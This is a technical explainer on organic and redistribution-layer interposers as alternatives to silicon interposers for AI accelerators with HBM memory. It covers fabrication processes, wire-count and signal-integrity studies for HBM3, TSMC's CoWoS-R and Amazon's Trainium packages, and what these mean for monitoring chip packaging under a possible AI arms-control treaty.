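# Organic and redistribution-layer interposers as substitutes for silicon interposers

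## What an interposer does, and why a treaty monitor might watch it

An interposer is a thin wiring layer between the chips in a package and the package's substrate, and it connects the chips to one another. AI accelerators, the processors that train and run large AI models, need one because each accelerator exchanges data with its memory over thousands of fine wires, more than an ordinary package substrate has room for. For years most accelerators used silicon interposers, which a chip factory makes on a silicon wafer. An organic interposer consists of copper lines in layers of polymer. Its lines are wider and further apart than those on silicon, and packaging companies can make it with much the same tools they use for phone chips.

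Organic interposers have coarser wires than silicon ones, so one question is how many memory channels and how much bandwidth an accelerator loses by using them. Another is whether an arms control treaty for AI could cover them. If governments agreed to limit AI chips, some body would have to monitor the factories, and the lithography and plating machines used to make organic interposers may be too common for it to count. A monitor that tracked only silicon-interposer lines would miss every chip packaged another way, but that gap is serious only if those chips perform well enough to be worth hiding.

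### From the processor down to the circuit board

An accelerator package has one or more processor dies (bare pieces of silicon circuitry) at the top, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, beside them. According to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026), each stack consists of several dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, stacked on a base die that handles traffic with the processor. Copper-filled holes called through-silicon vias run down through the DRAM dies to the base die.

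Microbumps, tiny metal contacts under the dies, join each die to the interposer. *HexaMesh* (2022), a paper on arranging many small chips in one package, gives their pitch, the distance between the centres of neighbouring bumps, as 30 to 60 micrometres (µm). The interposer's lines carry signals sideways between processor and memory, and its vertical connections carry power and outside signals through it. Larger solder contacts, known as C4 bumps, join the interposer's underside to the package substrate at a pitch of 150 to 200 µm. The substrate is a laminated board of polymer and copper that spreads the connections further apart and links them to the server's circuit board.

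That change of pitch explains much of the interposer's purpose. Nine times as many contacts fit into a given area at 50 µm as at 150 µm, so a chip mounted directly on the substrate would have about a ninth of the connections. The substrate is organic too, and packaging papers that compare "organic" with silicon often mean the substrate. An organic interposer is a separate layer on top of the substrate, with much finer lines.

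TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced processors, sells packages with either kind of interposer under the name CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). CoWoS-S has a silicon interposer and CoWoS-R an organic one. TSMC's *CoWoS* dates production of CoWoS-S from 2012 and volume production of CoWoS-R from 2023. The organic version is better suited to large packages. Patel's *Advanced Packaging Part 2* (2022) notes that the lithography machines that print chips expose at most 33 by 26 millimetres (858 square millimetres) at once, so a larger silicon interposer has to be stitched together from several exposures. TSMC makes silicon interposers up to about 3.3 times that area and recommends CoWoS-R or a hybrid, CoWoS-L, for anything bigger. An organic interposer is different from a silicon bridge, the small piece of densely wired silicon that CoWoS-L places among polymer layers beneath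 neighbouring chips. It is also different from a glass substrate, which *FoldedHexaTorus* (2025) lists as still under development.

### Why the memory needs many short wires

A processor that waits for data does no work, and in AI systems memory is often what it waits for. HBM gets most of its speed from width. The rate on a single data line, called the pin rate, is nothing extraordinary, but one stack has a thousand lines or more, and its bandwidth is the product of the two:

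bandwidth of a stack (GB/s) = data lines × pin rate (Gb/s) ÷ 8

A stack with 1,024 data lines running at 8 gigabits per second (Gb/s) each moves 8,192 gigabits every second, or 1,024 gigabytes at eight bits per byte. Siemens' *HBM3e and HBM4*, a guide for chip designers, lists HBM3E with 1,024 data lines and a little over 1.2 terabytes per second, or about 9.4 Gb/s per line. HBM4 has 2,048 lines, so it reaches 2 terabytes per second at only 8 Gb/s per line. The interposer must also carry address, command and clock lines, which these figures don't include.

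"Channel count" can mean two things in discussions of HBM. Strictly, a channel is an independently addressed part of one stack's interface. An HBM3E stack has 16 channels and an HBM4 stack has 32, each 64 data lines wide. People also use the term loosely for the number of stacks in an accelerator's package. AI Frontiers, for instance, assumes eight stacks per chip, the number on Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerator. Eight stacks of HBM3E would have 128 channels in the strict sense and 8,192 data lines. The distinction matters for organic interposers because a designer who runs short of wires can lower the pin rate and keep every channel, leave some channels of a stack unconnected (at least in principle), or fit fewer stacks. Each choice reduces bandwidth. Leaving channels unconnected or fitting fewer stacks also reduces memory capacity, because each channel leads to its own share of the stack's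 memory, which no other channel can reach. An outsider who counts stacks would notice missing stacks, but not a lower pin rate or unconnected channels.

The wires also have to be short, because a thin wire has high electrical resistance, and the longer it is, the harder the sending circuit has to drive it. *CLIPGen* (2026), a modelling study of links between chips, estimates that for circuits in TSMC's 16-nanometre process on a silicon interposer, the transmitter's energy per bit rises from 0.8 femtojoules at 2 millimetres to 28 at 9.5 millimetres and 234 at 20 millimetres. In *Signal Integrity of 2-μm-Pitch RDL Interposer for High-Performance Signal Processing*, Kudo, Tanaka and colleagues assumed a 7.1-millimetre line from an HBM3 stack to a processor, with 1.3 millimetres beneath the contacts at each end and 4.5 millimetres in between.

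In the same model, a thick-wired organic substrate outperforms a silicon interposer when the wires are longer than about 10 millimetres. At shorter lengths the substrate does worse, because its large bumps use about 60 femtojoules per bit however short the wire. Neither the substrate nor the silicon interposer represents an organic interposer, which combines small bumps with fairly thick lines, but TSMC advertises lower resistance and capacitance for the lines in CoWoS-R. A single wire in an organic interposer can therefore perform well. The difficulty is fitting enough wires side by side and preventing interference between them.

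### Two ways to build the wiring

To make a silicon interposer, the factory starts with a blank wafer and makes the vertical connections. It etches deep, narrow holes into the silicon, lines them with an insulator, and adds a barrier film to keep copper out of the silicon, followed by a thin copper seed layer. It then fills the holes with copper by electroplating and polishes the excess off the top. *Fabrication and Electrical Characterization of High Aspect Ratio Through-Silicon Vias* follows this order but uses a polymer liner instead of the usual oxide.

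The factory next makes the wires by a method called damascene. It deposits an insulating layer such as silicon dioxide, etches trenches into it, fills them with copper and polishes the surface flat, repeating these steps for each layer of wiring. Finally, it grinds away the back of the wafer until the copper in the holes shows through. Wires on silicon can be narrower than a micrometre mainly because polishing leaves every layer flat, which keeps the next exposure in focus, and because the trench walls hold the copper in place.

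Organic interposers come from a different trade, chip packaging. Packaging companies have long used redistribution layers (RDLs), layers of copper lines in polymer that carry signals sideways from a chip's contacts. In fan-out packaging, these lines extend past the chip's edge, which makes room for more contacts or wider spacing between them. Patel found it in most smartphones in 2022. Its suppliers include TSMC, Samsung, and outsourced semiconductor assembly and test companies (OSATs) such as ASE and Amkor, which package chips made by others. An organic interposer, also called an RDL interposer, is a stack of redistribution layers.

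The usual way to make the layers is the semi-additive process. Engineers at Amkor set it out in Semiconductor Engineering's *High Density Fan Out Packaging With Fine Pitch Embedded Trace RDL*, and so do Chu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Simulation for Predicting Thermo-Mechanical Behavior of Wafer-Level Cu-PI RDLs*. Pieced together, and with a temporary carrier underneath, the sequence runs as follows:

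1. Take a flat carrier, either a wafer or a glass panel, and coat it with a film that will later let go.
2. Coat the carrier with a light-sensitive polymer such as polyimide, expose it through a mask, and develop it so that small holes, the vias, open where one layer is to meet the next. Cure the polymer with heat.
3. Sputter a thin barrier metal, commonly titanium, and a copper seed layer over the whole surface, so that it conducts.
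4. Coat the seed with photoresist, expose it and develop it. This leaves open channels where the lines will run.
5. Electroplate copper, which grows only in the channels and the vias.
6. Strip the photoresist.
7. Etch away the bare seed and barrier metal between the lines, which would otherwise short them all together.
8. Start again with a new coat of polymer for the next layer.
9. Attach the chips, and release the carrier.

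The carrier can be much larger than a wafer. Chip Scale Review (2022) describes a line that builds on glass panels of 515 by 510 millimetres. The carrier can also be a silicon wafer. The Amkor engineers built four layers on one, attached a processor and HBM stacks, encased them in moulding compound, and then ground and etched the wafer away. An inspector who saw silicon wafers entering such a plant therefore could not conclude that it made silicon interposers.

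In that build, as in CoWoS-R, the chips go on after the wiring, an order called chip-last. TSMC's InFO, a fan-out package for phones and network switches, is chip-first, meaning the company embeds the chips and then builds the layers around them. Hu, Lin and colleagues (2023) write in *Wafer-scale Computing* that fan-out packaging on redistribution layers costs less than a silicon interposer but offers fewer wires.

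### What holds the lines at two micrometres

Engineers state the fineness of such wiring as line/space, the width of a wire and of the gap beside it. The pitch is the sum of the two, so 2/2 µm means a pitch of 4 µm. TSMC gives 2/2 µm as the minimum for CoWoS-R, and Kudo and colleagues at Dai Nippon Printing in Japan say large OSATs and chip vendors frequently demonstrate it. Two steps of the semi-additive process, patterning the photoresist and etching the seed, are mainly what prevent finer wiring.

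The photoresist acts as a mould for the copper, so it has to be at least as tall as the finished line, and the exposure has to be sharp from the top of the resist to the bottom. This gets harder as lines shrink. At a given wavelength, the narrowest line a lens can print scales with 1/NA, where NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens takes in, but the depth of focus scales with 1/NA². A lens that prints lines half as wide therefore stays in focus over a quarter of the depth. The surface is also uneven, because each coat of polymer rises and dips over the copper beneath it.

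Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Optimization of Fine-Pitch RDL for RDL Interposer*, list depth of focus, uneven surfaces and thick resist as the limits on conventional lithography for fine redistribution layers. At the Korean packaging company nepes, they made lines and spaces of 2 µm in a resist about 5 µm thick, after varying the exposure energy, focus and baking temperature. Too little exposure made the pattern collapse, and too hot a bake narrowed the features. Their paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and it shows images of good lines but reports no production yield. Hsiao, Ley and colleagues (2023), in *Polymer Based Dual Damascene Process for Fine Pitch RDL Advanced Packaging*, found that the thicker of their two resists, at about 3 µm, washed away entirely where the lines were 1 µm wide, while a 1.5 µm coat held.

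The liquid etchant that then clears the seed between the lines cuts sideways as well as down, so it also thins the lines and removes some of the metal beneath them. If it takes 0.2 µm from each side, a 10 µm line loses 4 percent of its width, a 2 µm line loses 20 percent, and a 1 µm line loses 40 percent. Hsiao and colleagues report that over-etched titanium leaves narrow lines poorly attached, and the Amkor engineers warn that tall, thin lines may topple or peel off. Semiconductor Engineering's *One Micron Damascene Redistribution for Fan-Out Wafer Level Packaging* lists undercut and erosion from the wet etch as significant obstacles at 1 µm.

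Other processes have produced wiring finer than 2/2 µm. Kudo and colleagues replaced the liquid etchant with a plasma that etches straight down, and made 1/1 µm lines, three times as tall as they were wide, on a 300 by 400 millimetre glass panel. The Amkor engineers avoided etching around the lines. They formed trenches in the polymer, filled them with copper and polished off the surplus, as a chip factory does, and reached 2 µm lines with 1 µm gaps. Their first samples failed a 96-hour test in heat and humidity because copper crept through the polymer and shorted most of the circuits. Samples passed after they changed the polymer and the process.

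These routes to finer lines rely on plasma etching or polishing, which the basic semi-additive process does not need. Finer organic interposers therefore require less common tools, and a monitor might find a 1 µm line easier to single out than a 2 µm one. The alternative is to stay at 2/2 µm and stack more signal layers, which needs no new kind of machine. But every layer adds cost and another cure at around 200 °C. Copper, polymer and silicon expand by different amounts when heated, which warps the wafer and makes it hard to align and bond. Chu and colleagues treat this warping as one of the main limits on yield.

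### Packaging as a checkpoint

Under an agreement that limited AI chips, a monitor would want to know how many accelerators exist, where they are and how they are being used. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the work into keeping watched facilities within the rules, bringing every newly made chip into a watched facility, and finding chips that are already hidden. Monitoring packaging is part of the second task. For this task, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a chain of custody, in which firms document each transfer of components along the supply chain, and physical inspection of chip factories with cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) adds monitoring for new factories and control over critical equipment. Even a small leak of chips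 would matter because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total, a point *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) makes in arguing for a search for existing chips.

A treaty monitor might watch packaging because it joins an accelerator's processor dies and HBM stacks, which come from different factories. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* calls joining them through CoWoS the basic blueprint for all advanced AI chips. Notes to one draft treaty, If Anyone Builds It's *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, list packaging as a step to monitor, after HBM production and processor fabrication, and suggest that inspectors could recognise AI chips partly by their large HBM capacity. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that monitoring is feasible because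 the supply chain is concentrated, with three firms making the HBM and TSMC dominating CoWoS without a rival at comparable scale or yield. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that tracking would become substantially harder if the supply chain spread out, and organic interposers could spread out packaging without spreading out the other steps. A hidden packaging line would still need processor dies and memory, but its owner might already have them. AI Frontiers estimates that Chinese firms stockpiled some 13 million HBM stacks before US export controls took effect in December 2024, enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerators. Inspections at HBM factories would come too late to catch those stacks, so the next place to intercept them is the packaging plant.

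## HBM3 test interposers: how many wires fit and how fast they run

Anyone who packaged stockpiled memory on organic interposers would want every channel connected and running at full speed. Engineers can mostly calculate whether the wires fit with arithmetic, but they have to simulate or measure how fast the wires can run, because speed depends on how much signal each wire loses and how much noise it picks up from its neighbours. Most of the published studies concern HBM3, a memory generation whose standard was published by the association JEDEC in January 2022. It allows up to 6.4 Gb/s per pin and 819 gigabytes per second per stack.

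### Counting wires along the edge

The wires leave a memory stack through the side that faces the processor, and they run next to one another on one or more signal layers. The number of signals they can carry is:

signals carried = edge length (mm) × signal layers × (1,000 ÷ pitch in µm) × share of wires not used as ground

The third term is the number of wires that fit into a millimetre. The last term is the share of those wires that carry signals, since designers often connect some wires to ground, a steady zero volts, to shield the signals on either side. If every second wire is a ground wire, the share is one half. GUC, a Taiwanese chip-design company, uses the same factor when it advertises a link between dies that works without shield wires, "effectively doubling the number of signal traces". Layers used entirely for ground or power don't count as signal layers.

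CoWoS-R's minimum line width and spacing are both 2 µm, so the minimum pitch is 4 µm. Each layer can fit 250 wires per millimetre, or 125 signal wires if every second wire is ground.

An HBM3 stack needs many more signals than its 1,024 data lines. *High-Bandwidth Memory (HBM3) Specifications Study (1)* (veritedemoi, 2023), a blog post on the JEDEC standard, lists the signals in one channel. It has 64 data lines, 18 lines for row and column commands, and 8 strobes, which set when the receiver reads the data. Another 8 lines handle error correction and report error severity, 8 more flag inverted bytes, and the remaining 14 or so are clock, parity, error-alarm and spare lines. That makes about 120 signals per channel and about 1,920 for the stack's 16 channels.

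The total is similar to those of older generations. JEDEC's table for HBM2 lists 212 signals for each of 8 channels, or 1,696 per stack. Zoschke, Oppermann and colleagues count about 1,700 for HBM2E in *Key Technologies and Design Aspects for Wafer Level Packaging*, a paper from the German research institute Fraunhofer IZM.

HBM stacks have become wider as their signal count has grown. Chip Scale Review (2023) gives stack widths of 7.8 mm for HBM2, 10 mm for HBM2E and 11 mm for HBM3, and Micron lists its HBM3E stack at 11 by 11 mm. Over 11 mm, 1,920 signals come to about 175 per millimetre. With half the wires as ground, one layer at a 4 µm pitch carries only 1,375 signals, but two layers carry 2,750, over 40 percent more than required.

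The table repeats the calculation for other kinds of wiring. *TSMC Packaging Technologies for Chiplets and 3D* (Yu, 2021) gives 0.4/0.4 µm for TSMC's silicon bridges, 5/5 µm for a wafer-sized fan-out package, and 10/10 µm for ordinary packages that place several chips directly on a substrate. TSMC says the wiring in its silicon bridges matches what it offers on its silicon interposers.

| Line/space | Wires per mm on one layer | Signals per layer over 11 mm, half the wires ground | Signal layers needed for 1,920 signals | HBM3 channels on two signal layers |
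|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4/0.4 µm (silicon) | 1,250 | 6,875 | 1 | 16 |
| 1/1 µm | 500 | 2,750 | 1 | 16 |
| 2/2 µm | 250 | 1,375 | 2 | 16 |
| 5/5 µm | 100 | 550 | 4 | 9 |
| 10/10 µm | 50 | 275 | 7 | 4 |

By this count, every channel fits on two signal layers at 2/2 µm, and some no longer fit somewhere between 2/2 and 5/5 µm. Each HBM3 channel provides about 51 gigabytes per second, so a stack with nine channels would deliver about 461 gigabytes per second and a stack with four about 205, compared with 819 for a stack with all its channels.

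### The crowded strip under the memory

The signals are not spread evenly along the edge, although the formula assumes they are. A stack's contacts sit in rows beneath it, and wires from the back rows have to pass between the contacts in front. On the interposer, each contact ends in a small copper pad called a land. Kudo and colleagues at Dai Nippon Printing studied a layout with lands 10 µm across and 73 µm apart from centre to centre, which leaves gaps of 63 µm. They report that an HBM3 interposer with two signal layers has to fit 12 signals through each gap on each layer. Across both layers, that is about 329 signals per millimetre, nearly twice the average over the whole edge.

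With 2/2 µm lines, 15 wires fit into a 63 µm gap on each layer. The 24 signals that have to pass through the gap therefore fit on two layers, 12 per layer, if they are unshielded. If every signal has a ground wire on both sides, only seven signals fit per layer, and the 24 signals need four layers. Kudo and colleagues also arrive at up to four layers. With 1/1 µm lines, 31 wires fit per layer and 15 of them can be shielded signals, so two layers are enough.

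Coarser wiring does much worse here than in the table. At 5/5 µm, only five wires fit between two lands, so the signals would need five layers without shielding and twelve with a ground on both sides of each signal. At 10/10 µm, only two wires fit. The real figures would probably be worse, because processes with coarse lines also tend to have large vias and lands. Fraunhofer's standard process, for example, has lines of at least 12 µm and large vias. When the institute reduced the lines to 7 µm, it also reduced the vias to 10 µm, and with 4 µm lines the vias are 8 µm across.

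An organic interposer with 2/2 µm lines and spaces can connect all 16 channels of an HBM3 stack, but it may need two more signal layers than one with finer wiring if the designer wants full shielding. Kudo and colleagues expect the extra layers to make organic interposers less competitive with silicon in mass production.

Silicon interposers have far more room for wires, but their designers don't always use it. *Occamy* (2025) describes a research processor from ETH Zürich with two compute dies and two HBM2E stacks on a silicon interposer. Its memory wires are 2.5 µm wide at a pitch of 4.1 µm, slightly coarser than CoWoS-R's minimum. The designers ran the wires on every other metal layer, put ground shields on the layers between, and kept each wire shorter than 4.9 mm. Because the shields were above and below the signal layers, no wires within those layers had to serve as ground.

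### Thick copper loses less

One reason to draw wide wires on silicon is to lower their resistance. A copper wire with a cross-section of one square micrometre has a resistance of about 17 ohms per millimetre.

In *Electrical design challenges in High Bandwidth Memory and Advanced Interface Bus interfaces* (2021), Mihai and Li of A*STAR, Singapore's public research agency, studied high-density fan-out packages as a way to carry HBM and the Advanced Interface Bus, another wide link between chips that runs at a modest rate per wire. They looked at two lines, one 2 µm wide and 2 µm thick, the other 1 µm by 1 µm. Over the 7.1 mm that Kudo and colleagues assume between memory and processor, the larger line would have a resistance of about 30 ohms and the smaller about 120. Kudo and colleagues therefore made their 1 µm lines 3 µm tall, which lowers the resistance to about 40 ohms.

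Engineers express the resulting loss in decibels (dB), where a loss of 6 dB halves the voltage. Zoschke and colleagues simulated lines of copper 2 µm thick in polymer layers 6 µm thick, at both 4/4 and 3/3 µm, and found a loss of around 0.2 dB per millimetre at frequencies up to 5 GHz. Over 7.1 mm that leaves about 85 percent of the voltage. In their comparison, 1 µm lines in silicon dioxide, as a chip factory would make them, lost considerably more. Such wiring is limited to copper about 1 µm thick and insulating layers about 2 µm thick.

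The thicker polymer also helps by keeping the line further from the ground layer beneath it. This lowers the capacitance, which is the charge the sending circuit must supply for a given change in voltage. Loss grows roughly with the square root of the frequency, because current at higher frequencies flows closer to the wire's surface and uses less of the copper. Doubling the pin rate therefore raises the loss by about 40 percent.

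The structure in the Fraunhofer paper is a hybrid, with polymer wiring on a silicon wafer that has through-silicon vias. It is still relevant to organic interposers because they use the same kind of wiring. For HBM2E, the researchers started with four layers at 4/4 µm. With half the wires as ground, the wire-counting formula gives 2,500 signals over a 10 mm edge, more than the 1,700 the memory needs. Even so, they had to compromise around the chip contacts, where the lands took up routing space. For HBM3, they planned to move to 3/3 µm.

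### Ground wires keep the noise down

When the voltage on one wire changes, its electric and magnetic fields induce a small pulse in the wires beside it. This interference, called crosstalk, can shift a neighbouring signal's voltage or make the signal arrive slightly early or late, an error known as jitter. HBM3 has little tolerance for either because its signals swing by only 0.4 volts. A ground wire between two signals absorbs much of the field, and a ground layer above or below does the same vertically.

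Zoschke and colleagues found no significant difference in crosstalk between polymer and silicon-dioxide wiring when signals and grounds were arranged similarly. Silicon's advantage in crosstalk comes from its finer lines, which leave room for more grounds. Widening the signal wires reduces loss but leaves less room for the grounds that shield them. The Fraunhofer researchers accepted some crosstalk to keep the loss low.

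Vias leave even less room for wires. In polymer they are several micrometres wide, and each needs a land wide enough to connect with it even if the layers are slightly misaligned. These lands take up space where the wires are most crowded. Signal Integrity Journal summarises a 2025 design study of an organic interposer for UCIe, an open standard for links between processor dies. The engineers wanted 36 Gb/s per wire, several times the rate of HBM3, but large vias and strict spacing rules increased crosstalk and kept them from routing all the signals out from under the chip.

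In simulation, grouping the vias between the microbumps solved the problem by opening wider passages for the wires. The best of the eleven layouts had signal wires 2 µm wide, ground wires 8.6 µm wide and gaps of 2 µm. Each signal takes up 14.6 µm, so a layer carries about 68 signals per millimetre instead of the 125 in the HBM3 example. At very high data rates, the ground wires can take more than half of the available width, so a signal share of one half in the formula would be too high.

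### Simulated HBM3 signals on one- and two-micrometre lines

Engineers judge whether a link works by looking at an eye diagram, which overlays the voltage traces of many successive bits. If ones and zeros stay clearly apart, the traces leave an open area in the middle, called the eye, where the receiver can sample the signal. Loss reduces the eye's height, jitter reduces its width, and crosstalk reduces both. An interface specification defines a keep-out area in the middle that no trace may enter.

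Kudo and colleagues (2023) simulated eye diagrams for three wiring layouts at HBM3's 6.4 Gb/s, each limited to two signal layers. In the first, 1 µm signal lines alternated with 1 µm ground lines. In the second, each pair of signal lines shared a ground line between them, with wider gaps between these groups. The third had 2 µm signal lines with a ground layer underneath but no ground lines between them, because shielded lines of that size would not have fit in two layers.

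The two layouts with 1 µm lines passed by a comfortable margin, and the one with a ground on both sides of each signal had the least crosstalk and jitter. The unshielded 2 µm lines also stayed out of the keep-out area, but crosstalk drove the voltage above and below the permitted range of 0 to 0.4 volts, as far as the maximum peak that HBM3 allows. The researchers concluded that these lines do not meet the specification.

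Although the voltage was out of range, the eye was still open at 6.4 Gb/s. A slower pin rate or a third signal layer might have brought the voltage back into range, but the paper tests neither for HBM3. The researchers work for the company that developed the 1 µm process, and they describe the 4 µm pitch as belonging to a competing interposer. By limiting both to two signal layers, they chose the condition that most favors their own process.

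In the same comparison for UCIe, over shorter wires of 2.4 mm, the unshielded 2 µm lines reached 16 Gb/s, while both layouts with 1 µm lines reached 32 Gb/s, the maximum in the standard. On this link at least, a designer can therefore keep all the signals with two layers of unshielded 2/2 µm wiring by accepting a lower rate.

All the signal results in the paper come from simulation. The researchers made both fine layouts on their glass panel but did not send HBM3 data through a finished interposer. In earlier work, they put a chain of about a thousand vias through 1,000 cycles of heating and cooling, and none failed.

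### Measured rates on CoWoS-R

TSMC shields its 2/2 µm lines to reduce crosstalk, even though this requires more layers. It describes the wiring in CoWoS-R as alternating ground and signal lines, with further ground shielding between the layers. Yang and colleagues tested such a design for HBM3 with two test chips.

The first chip, made in TSMC's 7-nanometre process, ran at 7.2 Gb/s per line. Its eye was open for more than 56 percent of the time each bit lasts, or about 78 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). The second, made in the 3-nanometre process, ran at 8.6 Gb/s with its eye open for 48 percent of the bit time, or about 56 picoseconds. The study's claim of 9.2 Gb/s, however, comes from a simulation of chip and interposer together, with an eye of 59.5 percent.

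The simulated eye at 9.2 Gb/s is wider than the measured eye at 8.6 Gb/s, although a faster signal should normally have a narrower eye. The simulated and measured circuits may have differed, or the simulation may have left out some of the noise in real hardware. Either way, 8.6 Gb/s is the highest rate the study's measurements support. With 1,024 data lines, that is about 1,100 gigabytes per second per stack, a third more than the HBM3 standard requires.

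The wires in this design lose 0.38 dB per millimetre, nearly twice as much as in Fraunhofer's simulation. At that rate, about 73 percent of the voltage would remain after 7.1 mm. CoWoS-R's lines can be narrower than Fraunhofer's, which may account for part of the difference. The shielding limits crosstalk at the sending end to −37.6 dB, about 1.3 percent of the voltage on the interfering line. The crosstalk figure is for 4.6 GHz, and the loss figure seems to be as well. This is the fundamental frequency of a 9.2 Gb/s signal that alternates between one and zero.

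GUC (2022) announced that it had run actual HBM3 memory at 7.2 Gb/s, using the first samples from SK hynix, on a platform that supports both CoWoS-S and CoWoS-R. GUC later said it had also validated its HBM3 circuits with Samsung's memory, and that its memory controller used more than 90 percent of the available bandwidth under random access. These figures come from GUC, which sells the designs.

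The Dai Nippon Printing simulation suggests that unshielded 2 µm lines may fall short of HBM3, but in these results, shielded lines in a package with a 4 µm minimum pitch exceed it. An organic interposer for HBM3 therefore doesn't need 1 µm lines or the plasma etching that Kudo and colleagues used to make them. A monitor who looked only for the 1 µm process would miss these interposers.

Micron rates its HBM3E at more than 9.2 Gb/s, so an interposer limited to 8.6 Gb/s would reduce a stack's bandwidth by about 7 percent. If the interposer reaches the simulated 9.2 Gb/s in practice, the stack would lose almost no bandwidth.

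Silicon interposers run into crosstalk at similar data rates. Haeyeon Kim and colleagues at the Korean university KAIST and SK hynix designed a shielding pattern for silicon that needs fewer metal layers, and they put its maximum at 7.1 Gb/s, according to the programme of IEEE's *EPEPS 2024* (2024). Signal Integrity Journal's *Innovative Interposer Solutions for HBM3/4* reports that conventional silicon layouts struggle above 7.2 Gb/s and that a new shielding structure raised the limit to 9.8 Gb/s. To reach the target of 12.8 Gb/s, the engineers had to add equalisation, which uses circuits in the receiver to correct predictable distortion. Since these circuits are part of the chip, a designer could also use them to compensate for an organic interposer, which the same study evaluated as an option.

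These rates come from tests with different chips, wire lengths and criteria for an acceptable eye diagram, so they don't show which material allows faster signaling, but they do show that fine wiring alone doesn't make a silicon interposer fast.

### HBM3 on a laminate

IBM designed HBM3 links for a laminate, the material of package substrates. *HBM3 Modules on Latest High Density Organic Laminate* (2023) describes a new type that allows lines and spaces of 1.5 µm, far finer than on an ordinary substrate. At the resulting 3 µm pitch, the formula gives 333 wires per millimetre and about 1,830 shielded signals per layer over 11 mm, slightly fewer than an HBM3 stack needs.

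In its study, IBM calculated a link budget to check whether the receiver has long enough to read each bit. At 6.4 Gb/s, a bit lasts 156 picoseconds. The calculation subtracts everything that reduces that time, such as jitter in the sending circuit, crosstalk and differences in arrival time between wires. IBM found a design with a positive margin, meaning some time was left over.

The IBM analysis also covered two manufacturing errors in the laminate: misaligned layers and insulation that is thicker or thinner than intended. Both matter more on organic material than on silicon because polymer layers warp and have uneven surfaces. If the insulation is too thick, for example, the ground layer is further from the signals and shields them less. Including these errors makes the analysis more realistic than an eye diagram for perfect wires, but it is still an analysis of a design.

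Of the other studies, Mihai and Li's combined simulation with electrical measurements of fan-out wiring. Such measurements can check the models behind the eye diagrams by showing how much signal a line loses and how strongly it affects its neighbours. They are a weaker test than the CoWoS-R study, in which working chips exchanged data at a stated rate.

### Good eyes and good yields

These results do not prove that organic interposers are practical. An eye diagram covers only a few wires, and a simulated one assumes that every wire has exactly the right dimensions. A manufacturer has to make thousands of these wires on every interposer without a break or a short circuit. An accelerator with eight HBM3 stacks has about 15,360 memory signals. At 7.1 mm each, their wires total 109 metres, often with a ground wire only 2 µm away.

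Even small defect rates matter with this many wires. If each signal wire had a 1 in 100,000 chance of a fatal defect, independently of the others, about 86 percent of interposers would have no defect in their memory wiring. At 1 in 10,000, the figure would drop to about 22 percent. HBM3's spare data lines could make some of the faulty interposers usable. Chip-last assembly also limits the losses, since the manufacturer can inspect the wiring before attaching any expensive chips.

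None of the four studies establishes yield, the share of interposers that are usable. Dai Nippon Printing showed that it could form the lines, IBM calculated timing margins, and A*STAR took electrical measurements. The CoWoS-R study measured working links, which required at least some good interposers but gives little indication of how many were defective. TSMC's volume production of CoWoS-R since 2023 is stronger evidence that yields are acceptable, at least for a company with its experience. A newcomer with the same tools might have to discard many more interposers, and would then need more machines, materials and time per finished accelerator.

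## Amazon's Trainium2 and Trainium3: organic interposers in production

Products are better evidence of yield than test chips, and the clearest example is Trainium, the AI accelerator line that Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, designs for its own data centres. Analysts report that Trainium2 and Trainium3 both use organic interposers. *Amazon's AI Self Sufficiency* (Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen, 2024) describes a cluster of 400,000 Trainium2 chips that AWS was installing for the AI company Anthropic. Each chip has two interposers, so that cluster alone needed 800,000.

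The package is reportedly CoWoS-R, whose lines and spaces go down to 2 µm. Trainium2 came out in 2024, which TSMC counts as the second year of volume production for CoWoS-R.

TSMC promotes CoWoS-R partly for packages larger than the 3.3-reticle limit of CoWoS-S. A polymer interposer bends more easily than a silicon one, so it puts less strain on the solder joints beneath it when the chips and the substrate expand by different amounts. TSMC has made 3.5-reticle CoWoS-L packages since 2024, but examples of CoWoS-R above 3.3 reticles are harder to find. TechPowerUp's report on the roadmap TSMC showed in 2025 gives CoWoS-R the same 3.3-reticle limit as CoWoS-S. Trainium's interposers are much smaller than that, so size doesn't explain why Amazon chose organic ones.

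### Two interposers in one package

The most detailed account is *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* (Patel, Nishball and Chu, 2025), from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis. It describes a Trainium3 package with two processor dies and four HBM3E stacks. Each die shares an organic interposer with two of the stacks, and each interposer has six layers of copper lines in polymer. Both interposers sit on one package substrate with twenty build-up layers, and the two processor dies exchange data through this substrate. Trainium2 has the same layout with an older processor die.

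Six layers is about what one would expect from HBM3's wire count. A stack needs two to four signal layers at 2/2 µm, depending on the shielding, which leaves at least two for ground and power. Patel and colleagues don't say how Amazon divides the six.

The chip-design company Marvell, reportedly the designer of Trainium2, has come close to confirming this description. Marvell (2025) announced a package for custom accelerators with four HBM3 or HBM3E stacks, six redistribution layers, and a separate interposer fitted to each processor die. It said that a "major hyperscaler", a company with very large data centres, had qualified the package and that production was increasing. Marvell didn't name Amazon, but few other products could match the package so closely.

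Marvell also says the package contains 1,390 square millimetres of silicon. If that figure covers the two processor dies, each interposer carries about 695 square millimetres of processor and two memory stacks of 121 square millimetres each. Together these take up about 940 square millimetres, or 1.1 reticle sizes, before any gaps between the chips. A single interposer for the whole package would need about 2.2 reticle sizes, so Amazon could have used one silicon interposer and stayed well within TSMC's limit.

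E. Jan Vardaman, president of the packaging consultancy TechSearch International, also lists Trainium2 under CoWoS-R in *Trends and Infrastructure for AI* (2025). She may have heard this from the same industry contacts as SemiAnalysis, so her listing is only partly independent evidence.

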